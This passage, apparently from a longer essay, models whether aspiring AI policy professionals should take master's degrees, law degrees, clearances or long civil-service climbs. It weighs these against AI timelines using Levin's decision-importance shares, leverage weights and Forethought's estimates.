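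Ord wrote before METR's estimate and the AI Futures Project's November forecast. Someone who accepts his argument can still shift the whole distribution earlier in response to both. But the AI Futures Project has revised its dates so often that it would be unwise to rule out the later years entirely.

### Decisions before and after the arrival of powerful AI

Levin argues in Multiplier that planners should ask when people will make the most important decisions about AI, instead of treating the arrival of a capability as a deadline. He uses *decision importance* to mean the share of consequential choices about AI that falls in a given period. Governments and companies have probably made some of those choices already, and they will make others shortly before or after AI becomes able to threaten human survival. If people avoid that danger, they will also have to decide how to use AI's capabilities,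 and those choices could matter just as much.

In a conversation with Levin, Greenblatt endorsed a rough split. The periods nearly match presidential terms, which begin on 20 January.

| Period | Who will be in office | Share of decision importance |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | Trump, with a new Congress from January 2027 | 15% |
| 2029 to 2032 | The president whose term begins in January 2029 | 25% |
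| 2033 to 2036 | The president whose term begins in January 2033 | 20% |
| After 2036 | Later presidents | 40% |

Greenblatt's dates for important decisions are later than his dates for AI capabilities. In the figures Levin reports, Greenblatt gives even odds that AI R&D will be fully automated by March 2031. If the importance of decisions is spread evenly within each period, half of the total falls by about the end of 2034, nearly four years later.

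The 15 per cent before 2029 looks small partly because little of that period is left. If the whole 15 per cent falls in 2027 and 2028, each of those years accounts for 7.5 per cent, compared with about 6 per cent for each year of the next presidential term and 5 per cent for each year of the term after. The 7.5 per cent figure would be lower if the 15 per cent includes decisions already made.

These numbers are one person's judgement. Nobody can count consequential choices exactly, and it isn't obvious how to date them. If Congress sets up a permanent testing agency in 2027 and the agency stops a dangerous model in 2034, some of the credit belongs to each year. The split also covers choices by companies and foreign governments, which a US official may have little influence over. Levin separately adjusts the split for leverage, meaning how much difference one person's work makes in each period.

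Greenblatt gave the split before the November forecasts, and someone who accepts those forecasts would probably put more weight on the next two years. The Super Intelligence Force is due to report in February 2027, about six weeks after the new Congress convenes. That Congress will serve until January 2029, so if a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, its members and Trump's appointees will make the first decisions about it. If Kapoor and his co-authors are right about institutions, officials who take office in 2033 or later will make many of the important decisions.

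## Does a government career pay off before transformative AI arrives?

A government career can be worthwhile before transformative AI arrives if the useful work starts soon. Long preparation is harder to justify because it takes up years when officials may be making important decisions. Whether the preparation is worth it depends mainly on how much it improves a person's later work and how much more a year of work matters now than in the 2030s.

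Trevor Levin quantifies this trade-off in *Timelines to what?* for someone deciding whether to get a master's in public policy. His numbers are guesses, but they show which assumptions matter most.

### A two-year master's

Levin makes four simplifying assumptions:

- The student would be on the course from January 2027 to December 2028 and have no impact on policy during that time.
- After the degree, she would have 40 per cent more impact each year than if she had gone straight into an entry-level policy job.
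- The advantage disappears after 2036, when the rest of her résumé matters more.
- Her yearly impact doesn't otherwise change.

Suppose she treats the end of 2033 as a deadline because it is her median date for transformative AI. If she starts work now, she has seven years at an impact of 1.0 per year, for a total of 7. If she gets the degree first, she has five years at 1.4 per year, for the same total.

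Levin then replaces the deadline with Greenblatt's rough estimate of how the importance of decisions is divided between periods, which puts 40 per cent after 2036. Multiplying each period's share by her impact in that period gives a score. The years after 2036 add the same amount to both choices, so the table leaves them out.

| Period | Importance | Work now | Degree first | Leverage weight | Work now, weighted | Degree first, weighted |
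|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–28 | 15 | 15 | 0 | 3 | 45 | 0 |
| 2029–32 | 25 | 25 | 35 | 1 | 25 | 35 |
| 2033–36 | 20 | 20 | 28 | 1 | 20 | 28 |
| Total | 60 | 60 | 63 | | 90 | 63 |

On importance alone, the degree scores slightly higher than starting work now, 63 to 60. In the last three columns, Levin adjusts for leverage by counting work before 2029 three times as heavily as work from 2029 to 2036, and work after 2036 a third as heavily. With that adjustment, starting work now leads 90 to 63.

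The 40 per cent boost is an assumption too, so it helps to know how large the boost would have to be. To break even, the gain after the degree must equal the loss during it:

break-even boost = weighted importance of the years given up ÷ weighted importance of the years that benefit

The degree would have to raise her impact by 33 per cent (15 ÷ 45) without leverage weights, or by 100 per cent (45 ÷ 45) with them. It could double her impact, for example, by getting her a post with twice the influence of the one she could have had without it.

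### How far to trust the weights

Levin gives two reasons for giving early work more weight. First, if powerful AI takes longer to arrive, more people, including world leaders, will probably turn to the problem, and existing efforts will have had time to work. Second, people can aim their efforts better when they know which companies, techniques and politicians are likely to be involved.

The figure of three has a much weaker basis. Levin adapted it from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey by Coefficient Giving, and says his weights are quite possibly "totally wrong". He thinks the arguments for a higher ratio are about as good as those for a lower one.

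In this example, the degree breaks even when the boost it gives is a third of the early weight, which means 40 per cent at a weight of 1.2 and 67 per cent at a weight of 2. Anyone who thinks work in 2027 and 2028 is even modestly more valuable than later work therefore has reason to doubt that the degree is worthwhile, unless they expect more from it than Levin assumes.

The break-even boost also depends on other assumptions. If decisions that governments and companies have already made account for a third of the importance before 2029, it falls to 22 per cent without leverage weights and 67 per cent with them. If the benefit of the degree lasts beyond 2036, it falls to 18 per cent without the weights and 77 per cent with them. Accepting the newest forecasts would raise it. If someone who accepts them doubles the early share to 30 per cent and shrinks the later ones in proportion, the break-even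 boost is 81 per cent even without leverage weights.

The assumption of constant impact may be the least realistic, since a newcomer who spends 2027 answering constituents' phone calls won't have much effect on AI policy. If each of her first two years on the job has 40 per cent of the impact of a later year, starting work now scores 63 with leverage weights, the same as the degree.

But the tie holds only if the degree lets her skip the junior period. If she still has to go through it in 2029 and 2030, the degree scores only about 53. Advisers who recommend a master's mostly do so because it lets people start in more senior roles, so an applicant should check what recent graduates of the course were hired to do.

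A part-time degree avoids much of the problem. Suppose it takes three years, from 2027 to 2029, and reduces her impact by a fifth while she studies. With the same 40 per cent boost afterwards, she scores 71 on importance alone, against 60 if she doesn't study. With leverage weights, she scores 95 against 90. If studying reduces her impact by 30 per cent instead, the weighted scores for studying and not studying are about equal. These figures are illustrative, but they support 80,000 Hours' advice to choose a short or part-time master's over a long degree if the main decisions are three to five years away.

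### A law degree and a clearance

The same method works for other delays. The next table again uses Levin's weights, on the assumptions that importance is spread evenly within each period and that any benefit ends after 2036.

| Choice | Assumed cost | Break-even boost, importance only | Break-even boost, with leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year master's | No impact in 2027 and 2028 | 33% | 100% |
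| Three-year law degree | No impact from 2027 to 2029 | 55% | 132% |
| Eight-month clearance wait | No impact from January to August 2027 | 9% | 20% |
| Twelve-month clearance wait | No impact in 2027 | 14% | 33% |

The table probably undervalues the law degree, because a licence to practise is still useful after 2036. If the boost to impact is permanent, the degree breaks even with a boost of 27 per cent on importance alone and 98 per cent with leverage. The second figure means nearly doubling someone's impact, which is a large effect for a degree. It is most plausible for someone who wants a job only lawyers can hold, such as drafting export rules as an agency attorney, and who would be much less useful as an analyst.

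The wait for a clearance is much easier to justify. A first Top Secret clearance at a contractor takes eight months on average, so the calculation compares an uncleared job that starts in January 2027 with a cleared one that starts in September. Even with the heavy weight on early work, the cleared job needs to be only 20 per cent more valuable to make up for the delay.

That is also close to a worst case, because most applicants keep their current job while they wait. If that job gives them half the impact of the uncleared post, the break-even boost falls to 10 per cent. The risk of being turned down makes little difference. For an applicant who has no impact while waiting, a 10 per cent chance of being turned down and taking the uncleared job in September instead raises the break-even boost from 20 to 22 per cent. A better reason to decline the cleared job would be that it has nothing to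 do with AI.

### Ten years to the SES or a fellowship now

The comparison between a long climb and a quick start is more speculative, because the climb pays off mostly after 2036. It needs more assumptions:

- One person begins a congressional fellowship in January 2027, having already won a place, then moves into staff jobs. Her yearly impact is 1.0 throughout.
- The other joins an agency at the same time as a junior analyst. Her impact is 0.5 a year until the end of 2036.
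- The analyst then either enters the SES or remains at middle level with an impact of 1.0.
- An SES member has ten times the impact of a junior analyst, or 5.0.

The last figure comes from Benjamin Todd, who guessed on the 80,000 Hours podcast in May 2026 that someone who has spent ten years rising to an influential government position may be able to help 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate. Ten years is optimistic for entry to the SES, given how long most members have served. These totals include the years after 2036.

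| Career | Importance only | With leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Fellowship, then staff jobs | 100 | 103 |
| Agency, reaches the SES | 230 | 112 |
| Agency, stays at middle level | 70 | 58 |

On importance alone, the agency is the better choice for an analyst with at least a 19 per cent chance of reaching the SES. With leverage weights, she needs at least an 84 per cent chance, which no newcomer has.

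The result depends heavily on Todd's multiplier. If an SES member has 100 times a junior analyst's impact, the required chances fall to 1.5 and 7 per cent, and an ambitious analyst might reasonably try to reach the SES. A multiplier that large might be right for the few officials who run the main AI offices, but it is implausible for the average SES member, who may manage a benefits programme or a regional office.

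The model also assumes that the analyst's impact stays flat for ten years and then jumps. If she instead reaches GS-13 after three years and has an impact of 1.0 from then on, the chance she needs at the lower multiplier falls to 7 per cent on importance alone and 48 per cent with leverage. The climb is worth more when the middle years are useful in themselves, so an analyst should prefer an office where GS-13s write AI rules to one where she would spend the decade waiting. The fellow's path is also risky, because she could lose her job at the next election.

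### Forethought's case against a heavy early weight

Levin's weight of three for early work determines the result of most of these comparisons. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note from the research organisation Forethought, examines whether early work deserves so much extra weight. It compares three scenarios, in which AI research and development is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, and asks how much good a person could do in each, setting aside how likely each one is.

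The note divides that good into two kinds. The first is reducing the risk that AI takes control from humanity. Its value is the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be if humans stayed in control. The second is improving that future, for instance by preventing a small group from using AI to seize power. Its value is the improvement multiplied by the chance that humans stay in control.

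People who favour short timelines usually point to the first factor in the first product, since the danger is greater and fewer people are working on it. Forethought adds that the second factor, the value of keeping humans in control, also varies. Two contributors estimated the chance of a near-best future by multiplying the chances of avoiding extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, putting people with good enough values in charge, and avoiding later failures of judgement or bargaining. One got 0.21 for the 2027 scenario and 0.27 for 2035, and the other got 0.044 and 0.068. By these estimates, keeping humans in control is worth 29 or 54 per cent more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one.

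A policymaker who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would need to cut it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good. Forethought finds it plausible that policymakers and researchers who already know the field well and can start at once would achieve this. It thinks funders should aim closer to 2035, because spending large sums well takes time. For people trying to improve the future in other ways, it tentatively suggests focusing on the longest scenario.

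If Levin's weight of three reflects only the greater scope for reducing risk, these estimates would lower it to between 1.9 and 2.3. The master's would then need a boost of 65 to 78 per cent, still well above the 40 per cent he assumes. Forethought's numbers therefore weaken his conclusion about the master's without reversing it. The estimates are also fragile, since the two contributors' figures for the same scenario differ by a factor of almost five, and the contributors acknowledge that on another day they could easily have ranked the short scenario highest.

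The note's distinction between people is more useful for government careers. A Senate committee aide who has worked on AI for three years can act in 2027, and so has good reason to use a weight like Levin's. A college senior with no policy experience mostly can't act that soon and should use a lower weight, because much of the extra value of the next two years is out of reach.

### Staying ready for an opening

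Some people who expect AI to automate its own research within one to four years think a policy career will have most of its effect in a few short, unpredictable periods, so adding up impact year by year may also be the wrong model. They recommend doing useful work now, close to where decisions might be made, while keeping the contacts and freedom to change jobs quickly. They also advise reconsidering the plan every few months, and consider a six-year doctorate a very bad bet.

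They argue that beginners can still become relevant in time, since some newcomers have become leading experts on a narrow subject within about 12 months. Many AI policy questions are so new that nobody has more than a couple of years' head start, and a determined person can read nearly everything written on one of them in a few months.

This is believable for knowledge, but less so for authority. A year of study could make someone the best-informed person in Washington on, say, how to verify where AI chips are, but it wouldn't give her a clearance, a grade or a boss who wants her advice. It is easy to overlook the newcomers who studied a subject just as hard and were never listened to. Past crises have mostly favoured people who already had both knowledge and contacts, which fits the advice to prepare but suggests that luck matters less than position.

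80,000 Hours gives similar advice, but its reason is that many AI policy careers won't matter much. It suggests becoming the person others consult when policy on a subject starts to change, and avoiding training that takes years, particularly if the key decisions are close. It also tells beginners to prioritise broad experience over specialising in AI, which can conflict with avoiding long training. A first job on agriculture or transport may teach someone how Congress works, but if the main decisions come in 2028, they could still be learning when those decisions are made.

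If posts differ as much as 80,000 Hours believes, choosing the right one matters more than most of the delays calculated above. With leverage weights, a person who works from January 2027 in a post with half the usual impact scores 45, while someone who takes the master's and then finds an ordinary post with the 40 per cent boost scores 63. An applicant with a poor offer might therefore do better to keep looking for six months, which lowers the score by about 11 points.

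### The case for a long career

Greenblatt's split places 60 per cent of decision importance after 2032. Levin gives the years after 2036 a low weight on the assumption that the problem will be less neglected by then. That reasoning may apply less to officials than to independent researchers. If the extra attention leads a future Congress to give an AI agency a large budget and new powers, the official who runs it will have more to direct than she would today, which makes her job more important.

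Early AI laws will also need revision. 80,000 Hours cites the opioid laws Congress passed in 2016 and 2018, which dealt mainly with prescriptions. Deaths kept rising until 2022 because illegally made fentanyl had become the main cause. A rule on AI models written in 2027 could become outdated in the same way, and someone would have to notice and know how to change it.

Government AI policy work takes institutional knowledge, such as who handles what, how an agency issues a rule and which objections will stop a draft. People learn most of this on the job, and the government lost a lot of it when staff left in 2025. In 80,000 Hours' *Ask a career advisor*, from February 2025, a federal employee with almost four years in AI policy and no leadership position asked whether to leave. The adviser said that staying could be worthwhile, since few government staff understood AI and its risks, and the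 shortage might get worse. Institutional knowledge is valuable even if transformative AI arrives soon. In a crisis in 2028, an official who knows how to get an emergency directive signed could be more useful than a newcomer with better ideas.

Preparing for a long career also protects against a wrong forecast. If AI progress stalls, a person who skipped every qualification to be in Washington by 2027 may be competing at 35 with people who have degrees, clearances and seniority. The same adviser told a worried computer science student to finish his degree, partly because he would need to be employable if AI progress slowed. Levin similarly argues that a master's degree is useful in many versions of the 2030s, whereas research aimed at a distant scenario depends on guessing what the world will look like.

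Even for a long career, the slowest route is not necessarily the best. 80,000 Hours recommends starting in the civil service mainly to people who already have substantial experience from elsewhere. Someone who starts in Congress in 2027 can also move to an agency at a higher grade in the 2030s and have some impact in both periods.

### Age, credentials and personal fit

*Benjamin Todd on why we're updating our career advice* (Qureshi, 2026) describes an interview in which Todd sets out three scenarios. In the first, companies automate AI research within a couple of years. In the second, bottlenecks delay this to the early 2030s. In the third, progress levels off, possibly for decades. He thinks younger people should generally focus on the second, because their ability to help is still growing fast. Established people have less to gain from further preparation and can concentrate on the first.

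The best year to aim for is the one with the highest product of a person's ability, the leverage of work on AI, and the chance that the decisions about AI are made that year. Todd describes it as the year when rising ability crosses falling leverage, but the two have different units, so where the curves cross depends on how they are scaled. If ability grows by 30 per cent a year while the product of the other two falls by 20 per cent, waiting another year raises the overall product slightly (1.3 × 0.8 = 1.04). Once growth in ability slows to 20 per cent, waiting reduces it. The advice therefore changes with age, although a 45-year-old engineer who is new to policy may be learning as fast as a graduate.

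Existing credentials change the calculation even more. Suppose someone is halfway through a two-year master's that she would finish in December 2027. For finishing to be worthwhile, the remaining year has to raise her later impact by only 14 per cent on importance alone, or 33 per cent with leverage. If finishing gives her the 40 per cent boost, she scores 94.5 with leverage weights, against 90 for leaving now. She should therefore finish the degree, even though the same assumptions weigh against starting it. Levin, who is on leave from his own master's, says he probably won't return. The boost may well be smaller for someone who already has a good job in the field.

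80,000 Hours' *Why AGI could be here soon* advises people with some experience, for example those aged 25 or over, to spend 20 to 200 hours reading about AI and meeting people in the field, then apply for jobs. If they get none, it advises them to find out the minimum they still need and acquire only that. An engineer might discover that employers want a policy writing sample, which takes weeks to produce, rather than another degree.

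Personal fit could outweigh all of this. 80,000 Hours says that people who suit a role can often have vastly more impact in it, and that poor fit often leads to burnout. On Levin's scale, with leverage weights, someone who goes straight to work but burns out and quits policy at the end of 2028 scores 45 for the years to 2036, while the person who took the degree and stayed scores 63. The one who skipped the degree would have to stay until late 2031 to catch up. A person who hates long, unpredictable hours may therefore have more effect through a slower career in an agency than through two years in Congress, even if she believes the early years matter most.

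### One career and a whole field

Levin's calculation is advice for one person, assuming everyone else's plans stay the same. It doesn't follow that everybody who wants to influence AI policy should skip graduate school. Early work gets more weight partly because so few people are working on the problem, and that weight would fall if thousands followed the advice.

Multiplying Greenblatt's shares by Levin's weights and rescaling them to 100 gives about 44 per cent for the years before 2029, 43 per cent for 2029 to 2036 and 13 per cent for later years. In a simple model of a field of 100 people, where each doubling of the number preparing for a period adds the same proportion of that period's value, the best division is 44 people preparing for the first period, 43 for the second and 13 for the third.

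Suppose 70 of the 100 people are already working on the years before 2029, 20 on 2029 to 2036, and 10 on later years. The next person would add more than three times as much by preparing for 2029 to 2036 as by joining the 70, so she could accept all of Levin's numbers and still be right to apply to law school.

Toby Ord favours this kind of specialisation. In a July 2026 interview with Wiblin, he agreed that work on short timelines has special advantages and that governments still do too little of it. But he rejected blanket advice to work only on projects that produce results within a year or two. He argued that people can choose different horizons, as long as they don't treat their own as certain or let everyone else plan for the same one. For example, he said, building a European alternative to American AI would be pointless if two years remain but might be the most important project of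 all if there are ten.

An individual can't prepare for several scenarios at once in this way. She spends 2027 either working in a congressional office or studying, and if AI arrives at the wrong time for her choice, most of her effort is wasted. A field can accept that outcome for some of its members, and it can assign each period to the people who give up the least by preparing for it. For example, an experienced aide can work on the orders and bills of 2027 while a 22-year-old, who would have little influence that year, studies law or starts at an agency.

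Nobody assigns people to these roles, however. Career advisers and funders come closest, since they can recommend different routes to different applicants and pay for some of the slower ones. Levin isn't sure that the AI safety field's current division of effort differs much from what his weights imply. There seems to be no public count of how many people are preparing for each period, so newcomers who want to prepare for the neglected one have to guess which it is.
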